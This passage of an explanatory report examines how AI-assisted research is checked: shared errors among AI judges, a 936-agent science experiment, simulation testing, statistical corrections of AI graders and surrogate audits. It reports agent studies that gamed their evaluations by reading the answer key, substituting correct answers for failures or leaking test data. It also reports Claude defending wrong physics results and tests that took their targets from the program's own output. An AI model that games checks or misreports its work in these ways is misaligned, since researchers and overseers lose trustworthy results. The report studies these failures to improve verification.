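| Three Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
| All six frontier models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90% |
| Frontier and open-weight together | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

The three models from different companies shared more of their errors than the three from Google did. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. So an agent that has another company's model review its work may get a less independent second opinion than people would expect.

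Adding weaker models doubled the effective number of judges, because frontier and open-weight models had an average correlation of only 0.07. But the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the best three judges alone, because the weaker models added mistakes of their own.

Hossain and colleagues don't know why frontier models share so many errors. Wrong reference labels could explain some of them, since judges that disagree with only 8% of the labels may be right in some of those cases. They tested this on a panel of weaker judges and found that random mistakes in the labels made little difference, but such mistakes may matter more for judges that are nearly always right.

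A different kind of AI system may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Both kinds may read grading rules too literally or lack conventions that human graders take for granted. The human graders disagreed with one another in some cases, so those supposed errors are debatable.

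All these measurements need correct answers, which new research lacks. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) finds some shared errors without them, by counting the contradictions that models share. For example, two models might both say yes when asked whether a surrogate is reliable at high pressure, and both say yes again when asked whether it is unreliable there. One of those answers must be wrong, so the models share at least one error. The count is only a minimum, because it misses errors that the models make consistently.

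### Reading a claim and running it

*A Society of AI Scientists* is the largest test so far of AI agents checking one another. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, lists it as the work of Schmidgall, Ahmad and 41 co-authors, posted on November 19. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, posted them to a shared server with their code and data, and reviewed each other's work. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, so reviewers often had the same underlying model as the agents whose work they reviewed.

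In the last week, one laboratory founded a journal with an agent as its editor. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. The referees read only the text of a paper. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. If half of all submissions have the flaw, an objection raises the probability that a paper has it from 50% to 11/21, or about 52%. The corrected papers acknowledged the weakness, and the editor concluded that text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

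When the credits that paid for the referees ran out, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions itself. Within 15 minutes it found a mismatch between the code and the claims in all three. In one, a program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. Another gave the model the functions it was meant to discover, and the third had a script that replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that answers had leaked into the test, and withdrew it. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

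A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The labels helped somewhat, but an editor who followed up only the major criticisms would have wasted half the effort and missed nearly a quarter of the criticisms that overturned the conclusion. The scripts may also contain errors, so these counts may be off.

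Running code helps against shared blind spots because the output doesn't depend on the models' judgment. Two models may both judge a method sound, but if its accuracy drops to 64.6% when the leaked answers are removed, it drops whichever model runs the test. But a model still has to choose to run that test, and a blind spot can affect that choice.

How much a check can find also depends on how much of the original work it reuses. Agents in the experiment recomputed headline findings from saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested. This rules out copying errors, but it would also have reproduced the 91.7%, because the leak had already raised the saved scores. Rerunning the whole program can also expose missing files or a lucky random start, but a script that replaces failures with correct answers will do so again on every run. Writing new code from the description of the method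 would avoid that fault, but separately written code can still fail in the same places, as the missile programs did.

Agents also misread results that were numerically correct. Of 552 abstracts that reported a non-significant result, 68% presented it as proof that there was no effect, but a test can miss a real effect. For example, suppose a training method raises a model's true success rate from 50% to 60%, and an agent tests each version on 50 tasks. Chance alone typically moves the difference between the two scores by about 10 percentage points, as much as the real improvement, so the test would be significant only about 17% of the time. In the other 83% of cases, an agent that reports "no effect" makes a silent error even though every number in the paper is correct.

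People make this mistake too, but it is a particularly good example of a correlated error because hundreds of agents made it in separate studies. Rerunning the code would not expose it. The journal's reviewers often noticed the broader problem, and flagged about three quarters of submissions for claiming too much. In another case, agents sent requests too fast, received thousands of error messages, and plotted them as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself.

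Communication can make checkers even less independent. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an approach that scored well early instead of exploring others. Even a separate reviewer on a small team may accept the team's premises. Torres describes an entrant in a protein-design competition who assigned one agent to be the reviewer and found that this helped but did not guarantee correct work, because the agents shared assumptions.

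These results come mostly from experiments on fairly small language models, chosen partly because agents could check everything by running code. In a field where a test takes months or requires a laboratory, a referee may have to rely on reading alone.

### When the checker is wrong

A checker has to be judged by its false alarms as well as the errors it catches, because one that objected to everything would never miss an error. Most papers don't have a major flaw, so false alarms are more common than people tend to expect. Suppose 50 of 1,000 papers have one, and an AI checker flags 80% of these and 10% of the sound papers. It raises 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about 30% of its alarms are real.

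Asking a second checker to confirm each alarm works well if the two checkers are independent. They would agree on 32 real flaws and about 10 false ones. But if each checker also raises half of the other's false alarms, they would agree on about 50 false flaws, and more than half of the confirmed flaws would be false.

In November 2026, a post on X announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had helped find 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers, after an audit of 50,000. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) objects that nearly all of those papers had received only a shallow screening for signs such as plagiarism, retractions and leftover chatbot text, which found very little. The 872 errors came from a closer look at 659 papers. That is an average of 1.3 major errors per paper, whereas 872 errors in 50,000 papers would be about one per 57 papers.

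Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at some of the alleged errors. The first concerned a 2015 simulation of how heavy elements build up in galaxies over time. According to the audit, the simulation matched observations only because the researchers had mixed different ways of calibrating the measurements. Torrey thought "match" was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence. He also thought the audit's corrected version relied on a calibration that specialists avoid. Torrey has no obvious reason to protect the 2015 paper, since he co-wrote one of the later papers that the audit cited against it.

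Durrett concludes that many of the 872 items on the list are the AI's errors, and that experts spent time correcting the machine when it should have been correcting them. That may well be right, but Torrey looked at only a few cases, in papers Torrey already knew. Those cases show that the list contains false alarms near the top, but we can't estimate from them how many of the 872 are real.

Mathematicians have had better results with AI checking. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, checked a few dozen papers with AI and got five alarms, all of them real. In one case, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found a mistake in a proof in a paper that Castillo-Ramirez had co-written. The sample is small, but the difference from astrophysics makes sense. A mathematician can check an alleged gap in a proof line by line, while deciding whether a simulation "matches" observations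 is partly a matter of judgement. *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI-assisted study of mistakes in published AI papers, avoided this difficulty by counting only objective, verifiable mistakes.

Even in mathematics, the share of papers with errors depends on what counts as an error. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) reports an AI search for counterexamples in 656 papers posted before August 2026. The search found a counterexample in 64% of them. In 28% of all the papers, the intended meaning was clear and only the literal wording failed. Another 30% had an error with a simple repair, and 6% had a central claim that needed reworking.

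Among 137 papers from August and September, only 1.5% had such a major error. Many mathematicians now run drafts through an AI model before posting them, which may explain the drop. If so, the literature has improved, but perhaps by less than the measured error rate has fallen. Authors who use models similar to the auditor's will remove the errors that such models can find, and a later audit will miss most of the errors that remain.

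### Replication as an echo

*The Industrialization of Research*, an essay by Emmanuel Jeannot (2026), starts from the view that science corrects itself because the people who check a result differ from those who produced it in their training, equipment and incentives. If agents with the same underlying model choose the hypothesis, run the experiment and validate the result, the validation provides no independent check on a bias in the choice of hypothesis. If another such agent repeats the study and agrees, Jeannot calls the agreement an echo that only looks like verification.

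An error can also spread over time, because developers train new models on recent publications. If a false result has passed a replication that only repeated the original error, later models may learn it as fact, design experiments around it and accept new results that fit it. A later model used as a checker would then share the error, even if it had no part in the original study.

The evidence for the first part is fairly good, given how many errors models share. But "echo" is too strong as a general description, because the agent editor found real faults in other agents' work once it read the code. People also share errors, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did. Chemists used the same faulty script for years, and researchers in 30 fields let test data leak into training. The essay's premise that errors in human research are largely uncorrelated therefore understates how often people make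 the same mistakes.

The second part is mostly conjecture. Model errors do enter the literature. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 citations of works that don't exist. They chose citations because it is easier to verify that a cited work exists than to verify most scientific claims. We can't tell from their count whether later models learn false findings from such papers, or whether those findings then distort new research.

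Jeannot offers no data on this step, and it may not be inevitable. Training sets usually contain contrary results, corrections and retractions too, and newer models can find errors in older papers, as they did in mathematics. In the experiment with 936 agents, chains of citations were no longer than chance would produce, which suggests that few errors could have spread far, at least within twelve weeks. But that archive is now public, so future models could be trained on it, including the abstracts that mistake a non-significant result for proof of no effect. A developer could test the conjecture by training two otherwise identical models, one with those abstracts and one without, and comparing how they interpret new null results.

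## Correcting cheap approximations with a few expensive checks

A laboratory measurement or a full simulation can reveal errors that two AI reviewers might both miss, because its result doesn't depend on their judgment. These checks are too slow to run on everything, but a few well-chosen ones can often remove an approximation's error, or at least show how large it is.

### Standard tests of a simulation

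Engineers tested simulation code long before AI wrote any. In the method of manufactured solutions, the tester starts with an answer and works backwards to the problem. Take the heated rod again, with both ends at temperature 0 and the equation −k u″ = s. Choose any temperature curve that fits the ends, say u = sin(πx). Putting it into the equation gives the heat source that would produce it:

s = kπ² sin(πx)

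The tester runs the program with this source and compares the output with sin(πx). The test is valid even though nobody would heat a real rod this way.

The program calculates the temperature only at the points of a grid, so the match is never perfect. With the usual method, the output is 0.83% too high on a grid of 10 intervals, 0.21% on 20 and 0.05% on 40. Halving the spacing divides the error by four, as theory predicts for this method. If the code mistakenly doubled k, the output would approach half the correct value as the grid got finer.

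Grid refinement works even when nobody knows the exact answer. The tester solves the same problem on several grids and checks whether the results converge. The tester can also use these results to correct the answer. Doubling the number of intervals cuts the error by a factor of four, so the difference between the 10-interval and 20-interval results is about three times the error left in the finer one. Subtracting a third of that difference from the 20-interval result leaves an error of about 0.001%, which would otherwise take nearly 300 intervals. This correction works only if both grids are already fine enough for the error to shrink at the expected rate.

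A conservation check compares what goes into a simulation with what comes out, for example in energy or mass.

In *spectroxide*, Baker, Liu and Mishra-Sharma (2026) describe a program of about 12,000 lines that Claude Code wrote under their supervision. It calculates how energy released in the early universe would have changed the spectrum of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from that time. The finished program does well on three numerical tests. Its errors against manufactured solutions fall at the expected rates, its two main outputs change by at most 0.5% between 4,000 and 8,000 grid points, and a process that should conserve photons does so to the last digit.

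Earlier versions had passed the project's whole test suite despite serious errors in the physics. In one, a process that creates photons was about 100 billion times too weak. That version passed 375 tests because the tests that depended on this process took their target values from the program's own output. Another version conserved energy but put some of it into the wrong part of the spectrum, which a check of energy conservation can't detect. A third left out the cooling of electrons as the universe expands. That effect was far smaller than the signals in the tests, and the physicists noticed the mistake only when they read the equation in a draft of their paper. When they questioned wrong results, Claude tended to argue that the results were right, much as it did in the graphene project.

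Baker and colleagues point out that manufactured solutions confirm only that a program correctly solves the equations in its code. To check whether those are the right equations, researchers have to compare the program's results with something outside it, ideally an experiment. Experiments can't help much here yet, because the distortions that standard cosmology predicts are too small for any existing instrument to detect. The physicists instead compared their results with published calculations, which is how they found the missing photons. This comparison would not reveal a mistake that the published calculations share.

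### Solve roughly, then correct the remainder

Iterative refinement turns a rough solver into an accurate one. Suppose a machine has to solve 7x = 1 but can't divide exactly, so it multiplies by 0.14, which is 2% less than 1/7. It can still multiply and subtract precisely, so it can calculate the residual, 1 − 7x, which measures how far its answer is from satisfying the equation. It then applies the rough solver to this residual and adds the result to its answer.

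| Round | Answer x | Residual 1 − 7x | Correction (0.14 × residual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.0028 |
| 1 | 0.1428 | 0.0004 | 0.000056 |
| 2 | 0.142856 | 0.000008 | 0.00000112 |
| 3 | 0.14285712 | 0.00000016 | |

The true answer is 0.142857142…, and each round makes the error 50 times smaller. The solver is always 2% off, but each round applies it only to the remainder from the round before.

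The same steps work for a system of many equations, Ax = b, where A is a table of known coefficients:

1. Solve Ax = b roughly.
2. Calculate the residual r = b − Ax precisely.
3. Solve Ad = r roughly.
4. Replace x with x + d, and repeat from step 2.

This saves effort because checking an answer takes far fewer operations than finding one. For 10,000 equations, solving them with the standard method takes about 670 billion operations, while calculating a residual takes about 200 million.

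James Wilkinson and colleagues used the method as early as 1948, according to Carson (2026) in *Balancing Inexactness in Mixed Precision Matrix Computations*. The method has become more valuable because modern chips are much faster at low-precision arithmetic. El Capitan, which Carson lists as the world's fastest computer, solves equations at 1.8 exaflops (billion billion operations per second) in ordinary double precision. On a benchmark that allows low precision with refinement but requires the same final accuracy, it reaches the equivalent of 16.7 exaflops.

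The rough solver must be good enough for each correction to remove more error than it adds. If the machine multiplied by 0.3 instead of 0.14, the error would grow by 10% each round. This failure is easy to detect because the residual grows too. With 16-bit numbers, standard theory does not guarantee that the method works beyond roughly 10,000 equations, though Carson notes that such limits are based on the worst case and may be too strict.

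Refinement also can't correct a mistake in the equations themselves, such as those in the MooseBench files.

### Let the surrogate screen and the simulation decide

Researchers often want the whole range of answers that fit their data. For example, many patterns of underground rock could explain the same pressure readings from a well. The Metropolis–Hastings method explores them by a kind of random walk. From the current pattern u, it proposes a slightly different pattern v and moves there with probability

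min(1, f(v)/f(u))

where f measures how probable a pattern is given the data. (This version assumes that a step from u to v is as likely to be proposed as the reverse.) Over a long walk, the time spent at each pattern is proportional to f. But every proposal needs a full simulation to calculate f(v), and a walk may have many thousands of steps.

Delayed acceptance, which Christen and Fox introduced, adds a surrogate g that approximates f. A proposal first has to pass a screening with probability

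min(1, g(v)/g(u))

If it fails, the walk stays where it is, at almost no cost. If it passes, the computer runs the full simulation and accepts the move with probability

min(1, [f(v)/f(u)] × [g(u)/g(v)])

The last factor cancels the surrogate's bias. Suppose there are only two patterns, A and B, and B is twice as probable as A, but the surrogate makes it four times as probable. A move from A to B always passes the screening and then succeeds with probability 2/4, or 0.5. A move from B to A passes the screening with probability 0.25 and then always succeeds. Moves from A to B are therefore twice as likely as moves back, so the walk spends twice as long at B, which is correct even though the surrogate was wrong by a factor of two.

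*Randomized Reduced Forward Models for Efficient Metropolis--Hastings MCMC* (2020) notes that the walk is guaranteed to converge to the correct distribution under mild conditions. *Delayed acceptance sampling with Hamiltonian proposal subchains for random field materials inference* (2026) specifies one that matters a great deal in practice: the surrogate must give some probability to every pattern that is possible under the full simulation. If it gives a pattern zero probability, the walk will never reach that pattern, and the output will not show that it is missing. If it gives a pattern a tiny probability, the guarantee still holds, but the walk might take years to reach it.

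The savings can be modest. In an example from *Posterior exploration for computationally intensive forward models* (2024), the method took about 66% of the original computing effort with one approximate simulator and didn't help with a coarser one.

The share of proposals that the full simulation accepts is also a useful test of the surrogate. *Neural network surrogates with uncertainty quantification for inverse problems* (2026) proves that this share approaches 100% as the surrogate's error shrinks to zero. But a high share doesn't show that the surrogate is accurate everywhere, because the full simulation only checks proposals that have passed the surrogate. A surrogate that is accurate in one region but wrongly rejects proposals from another could still have a very high share.

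### Correcting an average

Sometimes a researcher only needs an average, such as the share of an AI model's answers that are correct. Suppose an AI grader marks 10,000 answers and passes 70% of them. People then check another 200 answers, drawn at random from the same source, and find that the grader's pass rate on these is 8 percentage points too high. The obvious correction is to subtract those 8 points from 70%, which gives 62%.

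*Prediction-Powered Inference*, by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), shows how to put an honest error bar on such an estimate without assuming anything about how the grader works. If n is the number of checked cases and N the number the grader marked alone, the standard error is

√(σ_d²/n + σ_f²/N)

where σ_d² is the variance of the discrepancies between grader and people, and σ_f² is the variance of the grader's marks.

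The 0.08 alone doesn't determine the standard error, because graders with the same average bias can make different numbers of mistakes. Say that this one wrongly passed 20 of the 200 answers and wrongly failed 4. The average discrepancy is (20 − 4)/200 = 0.08, and its variance is 24/200 − 0.08², or about 0.114. The variance of the marks is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. The standard error is then

√(0.114/200 + 0.21/10,000) ≈ 0.024

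Using the 200 checked answers alone would give √(0.62 × 0.38/200), or about 0.034.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 AI grades alone | 0.70 | 0.005 | 0.69 to 0.71 |
| 200 checked answers alone | 0.62 | 0.034 | 0.55 to 0.69 |
| Both together | 0.62 | 0.024 | 0.57 to 0.67 |

The AI grades alone give the most precise result, but it is the only wrong one. Without the AI grades, people would have to check about 400 answers to match the precision of the combined result, so the 10,000 AI grades add about as much precision as 200 human grades.

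The combination also protects against an unlucky sample. If the 200 answers happened to be easier than usual, people might pass 65% of them and the grader 73%. The sample alone would give an estimate of 0.65, but the discrepancy would still be 0.08, so the combined estimate would stay at 0.62.

A bad grader can make the estimate less precise than having no grader. If it passed 70% of answers at random, the standard error would rise to about 0.047. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the grader's marks by a factor λ chosen from the data. With λ = 1 the method works as above, and with λ = 0 the grader's marks have no effect. As a rule of thumb, according to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the share of human checks saved is about R², the share of the variation in correct marks that the grader explains. R² is about 0.56 for the grader in this example, so with the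 best λ it would save slightly over half of the checks. The formulas become less reliable with fewer than 20 checked cases.

The simple method also assumes that nobody trained the grader on the checked answers. A grader trained on them would probably do unusually well on them, so its bias would look too small. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) avoids this by training the grader on part of the checked data, measuring its error on the rest, and repeating the process with a different part held out each time. No version can correct for the human checkers' mistakes, because all of them treat the checkers' marks as the truth.

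### Why the checked cases must be random

The correction of 0.08 is valid for all 10,000 answers only if the 200 checked ones are representative. Suppose half of the answers are short, and the grader scores those 0.02 too high on average and the long ones 0.14 too high. An agent that checks 200 short answers because they take less time will report 0.68 instead of 0.62. The error bar will probably be small too, since the grader's scores on short answers rarely differ from people's.

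A random sample can give some answers a higher chance of selection than others. The agent could check 50 short and 150 long answers, average the discrepancies within each group, and weight the two averages equally, since each group makes up half of the answers. It would get 0.08 again, but with more of the checks spent on long answers, where the grader is worse. Chance still has to decide which answers within each group get checked, and every answer needs a known chance of selection. Having ordinary code make the draw is safer than leaving it to the agent.

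A correction based on the average error doesn't guarantee an accurate result in any single case. It is least reliable for the winner of a search, because picking the best score favors candidates that the approximation overrates, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. As the search moves into new regions, researchers therefore have to check candidates from those regions too.

*Learning While Searching*, by Obeed and Jian (2026), describes a design method that uses full simulations to correct a surrogate model. A neural network proposes a design, a full simulation tests it, and the surrogate learns from the result at that point. The surrogate then gives the direction in which to change the design. It also retrains periodically on all the simulations so far. On two test problems, 92% and 79% of the steps reduced the true error with this retraining, compared with 47% without it. For a radio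 filter, the method reached a design that met the requirements after about 1,200 simulations, while a surrogate-based genetic search took 16,300. A standard optimizer did better when only a few simulations could be run. The method keeps the design with the best simulated response, so the surrogate's errors can waste simulations but don't inflate the reported result.

### Auditing the winners

In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (August 2026), Ma and Zhao turn this idea into a general rule. Researchers may use a surrogate's predictions however they like to choose what a search tries next, but they must base every conclusion they certify, such as which candidate is best or when to stop, on reference calculations alone.

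They prove that this separation is enough to protect the conclusions from the surrogate, even one designed to mislead. They also prove that the separation can't simply be dropped, because a search that counts predictions as measurements can certify the wrong candidate with complete confidence and no real measurements, using the model's own predictions as evidence that the model is right.

Researchers may still want to know how far they can trust a surrogate's choices. The usual approach is to check it on random candidates, but Ma and Zhao show how misleading this can be. Suppose a surrogate badly overrates a fraction p of all candidates. When it picks the best of N, the chance that its winner is one of these can be as high as

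1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 1% and N = 100, that is 63%. It can also be zero, if the overrated candidates are all too poor to rank first even when overrated.

Their audit therefore imitates the search. Each round draws a new random pool of candidates, uses the surrogate to pick a winner, and checks that winner with the reference calculation. This gives a random sample of the surrogate's choices instead of its predictions. If about 300 rounds produce no bad winner, then with 95% confidence at most 1% of the surrogate's winners are bad. For pools of 100, getting the same assurance from random candidates would take roughly 100 times as many checks.

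The number of checks an audit needs depends on what it has to guarantee. With 120 checks, it can set a minimum value that most later winners should reach. Showing that the surrogate's choice is nearly the best in its pool takes many more. For pools of 100, an audit needs at least 5,990 reference calculations to show that the choice falls short of this standard no more than 10% of the time, and Ma and Zhao prove that no other kind of audit could do it with far fewer in the worst case. Both guarantees apply only to one trained surrogate and one source of candidates, so the audit has to be repeated if the surrogate is retrained or the way candidates are generated changes.

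To test this, Ma and Zhao used three tasks in which they knew the true value of every candidate. Two involved choosing settings for a machine-learning method, and the third choosing among 15,625 small neural networks. On one task, two surrogates built by the same recipe each overrated about 25% of random candidates, so a check on random candidates could not have told them apart. But when each was used to pick the best of 1,000 candidates, one never picked a badly overrated winner and the other always did.

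Across 432 surrogates, the audit's measure had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with how much the surrogates' choices actually lost, even with only 120 rounds. The correlation for R² was as low as 0.33. All 12 minimum values that the audit set for the neural-network task held up. When Ma and Zhao repeated the audits on different image datasets, all 24 new minimums also held up.

Using an audited surrogate can also save more reference calculations than the audit requires. Finding a neural network in the top 1% took 25 times fewer reference calculations with an audited surrogate than by testing random candidates. Including the calculations for the audit and the surrogate's training data, finding 100 such networks took about 14 times fewer. Random testing is a weak baseline, however, and Ma and Zhao acknowledge that a better search without a surrogate could close some of the gap. A surrogate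 saves nothing if the task is to certify the best item on a fixed list and measuring one item gives no information about the others, because every item then needs its own check.

The proofs apply to any field, but all three tests come from machine learning, where a reference calculation is a training run that gives a clear number. Measurements are noisier in chemistry and materials science, which the paper targets. The theory allows for random noise, but a biased laboratory instrument would also bias the audit.

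Ma and Zhao also give good evidence on which predictions to check first once a surrogate has failed. They took accurate predictions, inflated some of them, and counted how many they had to correct before the surrogate passed again. When they started with the highest predictions, they needed between 50 and 530 corrections. When they went in random order, 6,400 corrections didn't fix any of the cases. So random checks are right for measuring an average, but checks meant to repair a search should start with the candidates it is about to choose.

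### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, every step can be checked. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a small, trusted program can confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. Whether an AI model found the proof by guesswork or after a thousand failed attempts doesn't affect the result. The checker would stop at a sign error like the one that led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts in October 2026.

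However, Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. One example is VP ≠ VNP, a statement from theoretical computer science about the permanent of a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc, while the better-known determinant is ad − bc. There are fast ways to calculate the determinant of a large table. VP ≠ VNP is the claim that there are none for the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications needed must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

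If someone wrote this statement in Lean but accidentally left negative numbers out of the definition of a calculation, Lean would accept a correct proof of a much weaker theorem, one that mathematicians have known since the early 1980s. Lean would report success, and a non-specialist would not notice the difference. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it uses to check that they match the intended theorem. This is much less work than reading the proof. The MooseBench verifier leaves the same kind of check undone because it takes the specification as given.

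A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, but few other sciences have anything like this. To check a prediction about what a protein does, a biologist has to make the protein and test it in a living system, as Hall explains in the September 2026 article *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

### What checking costs

When a reference calculation is expensive, the main question is how many are enough. For rare errors the answer is discouraging. If a fraction p of cases is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n random checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

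p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After n checks without a failure, a researcher can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/n. If 200 checked cases out of 10,000 are all correct, the error rate could still be 1.5%, or 150 wrong cases. The 300 rounds in Ma and Zhao's audit follow from the same rule.

| Error rate to rule out | Checks needed, all without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
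| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

If one of the n checks finds an error, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The rule also assumes that the check never misses an error. If it catches only a share d of them, the limit after n clean checks is 3/(nd), so 300 clean checks by a reviewer who catches half of all errors rule out only error rates above 2%, rather than 1%.

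Many scientists already have more hypotheses than they can test. *AI in Science*, by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) at Google, Google DeepMind, MIT and other institutions, includes a September 2026 survey of 637 scientists. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, but 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. According to Hall, about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

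Checking also uses up some of the time that AI saves. Among surveyed scientists who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it checking AI output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. These are the scientists' own estimates, and frequent AI users may be overrepresented because the survey recruited through online panels. The survey also didn't measure how good the checks were.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. More capable agents could make this harder, since testing their hypotheses often requires the same equipment as auditing surrogates. A laboratory that can run 300 experiments a year would have to use all of them to show that one surrogate's choices are bad no more than 1% of the time, and would have to start again after retraining the surrogate.

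## What stands in for the real target in automated AI and alignment research

A chemist who doubts a surrogate can run the reference calculation, though this is expensive. In AI research, the equivalent check may be a training run too expensive to do more than once, or it may not exist, because the question is how a model will behave in situations it has not yet faced. Researchers therefore train small models for a short time to predict what would work in a large one. They also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule, to measure abilities and dispositions such as a tendency to lie. A benchmark score is a proxy measure, a measurable quantity used in place of the property researchers care about. When scoring requires judgement, researchers often have an AI model do the grading instead of a person. Research agents rely on all these substitutes too, and use them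 much faster than people do.

### A ranking that reverses with size

Researchers usually compare training methods by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Loss tends to fall along a smooth curve as the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) grows. Suppose two methods follow these curves, where N is the number of parameters in thousands:

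loss of A = 1.8 + 8N^(−0.3)

loss of B = 2.0 + 5N^(−0.3)

The constant is the loss that an enormous model would approach, and the other term is the part that extra parameters can remove.

| Parameters | Loss of A | Loss of B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.81 | 2.63 | B |
| 8.3 million | 2.33 | 2.33 | Equal |
| 100 million | 2.05 | 2.16 | A |
| 1 billion | 1.93 | 2.08 | A |

An agent that compares the methods at 1 million parameters will pick B, and repeating the runs will only make it more confident. Testing several sizes would help, because B's lead shrinks from 0.18 at 1 million parameters to 0.11 at 2 million and 0.05 at 4 million. An agent that plotted these gaps would see A catching up, unless random differences between runs hid the trend.

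In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how well small runs guide a common decision, the choice of training text. They trained models on 25 "recipes" for selecting and mixing text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random starts each. Ranking the recipes by the benchmark scores of the 150-million-parameter models put about 80% of the 300 pairs in the same order as at 1 billion parameters, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of the roughly 60 pairs in the wrong order were probably close calls, since scores from repeated runs of a single recipe at the largest size could vary by as much as two percentage points.

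Fitting a curve to results from several model sizes should in principle predict when one recipe will overtake another as size increases. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight such methods, and none led to better decisions than ranking the recipes at a single size with the same amount of computing.

How well small runs predicted the order depended heavily on the test. For ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, runs with about a hundred-thousandth of the computing already predicted it well. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, nothing beat chance except partly finished runs of the full-size models. It often helped to record how much probability a small model gave to the correct answer, because better training can slightly raise that probability even when the model still fails every problem in a programming benchmark. With this measure, predictions for two programming benchmarks went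 from nearly useless to about 80% accurate, but two mathematics benchmarks showed no such gain.

### Fair comparisons that mislead

At each model size, Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for every data recipe, as most researchers do to keep the comparison fair. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) object in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that a company would tune the settings to whichever recipe it chose. A recipe that wins under fixed settings may lose when each recipe is trained with its own best settings.

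The setting that matters most is the learning rate η, the size of the steps in which training changes the parameters. After one step, the improvement in loss is roughly

ηa − η²c

where a measures how strongly the data push the model in a useful direction and c measures the harm from overshooting. Take two invented datasets, P with a = 3 and c = 1, and Q with a = 2 and c = 0.5. At η = 1.5, P improves the loss by 2.25 and Q by 1.88. At η = 2.5, P manages only 1.25 and Q still gets 1.88. Each dataset's best possible result is 2.25 for P and 2.0 for Q, so P is the better choice, but a researcher who happened to fix η at 2.5 would conclude the opposite.

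Wang and colleagues saw a reversal like this in real training, when a slight increase in the learning rate changed which of two versions of a dataset looked better. They recommend training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. The η² term then almost vanishes, so the ranking depends on a alone. This ranking can differ from the one after tuning (if Q's c were 0.2, Q would win after tuning). But they prove that the order is preserved for a simple type of very wide network, and they tested it for language models on 23 recipes.

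The correlation between the small models' ranking and the ranking of larger models tuned to each recipe was below 0.75 with ordinary learning rates and above 0.92 with low ones. Relying on the runs with ordinary rates could increase loss by more than 0.25, which is larger than the gap between A and B at a billion parameters. Neither study tested models above 1 billion parameters, and commercial models are far larger.

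### Agents that optimise five-minute runs

In early 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let a coding agent improve the training of a small language model for two days. According to Fortune (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. This tested whether the gains carry over, but only for all the changes together, so some of them may do nothing or do harm at the larger size. The larger model was still fairly small.

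Other developers now use Karpathy's set-up to compare research agents. Each experiment is a five-minute training run on one graphics processor, and the score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode a byte of new text (lower is better). *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of agents that reached about 0.978 in 34 experiments, while a single agent needed 65. In a second trial, both started from 0.9777. The team found seven more improvements in 93 experiments and reached 0.9730, while the single agent found none in 100. In the *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), four systems' best scores on this task range from 0.9748 to 0.9799.

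Chance could produce some differences this small. If rerunning an unchanged program typically moved the score by 0.001, the best of 100 reruns would look 0.0025 better than a typical one through the optimizer's curse alone. That is more than the 0.0010 gap between the top two systems in Sakana's comparison. The team's gain of 0.0047 would be too large to explain this way.

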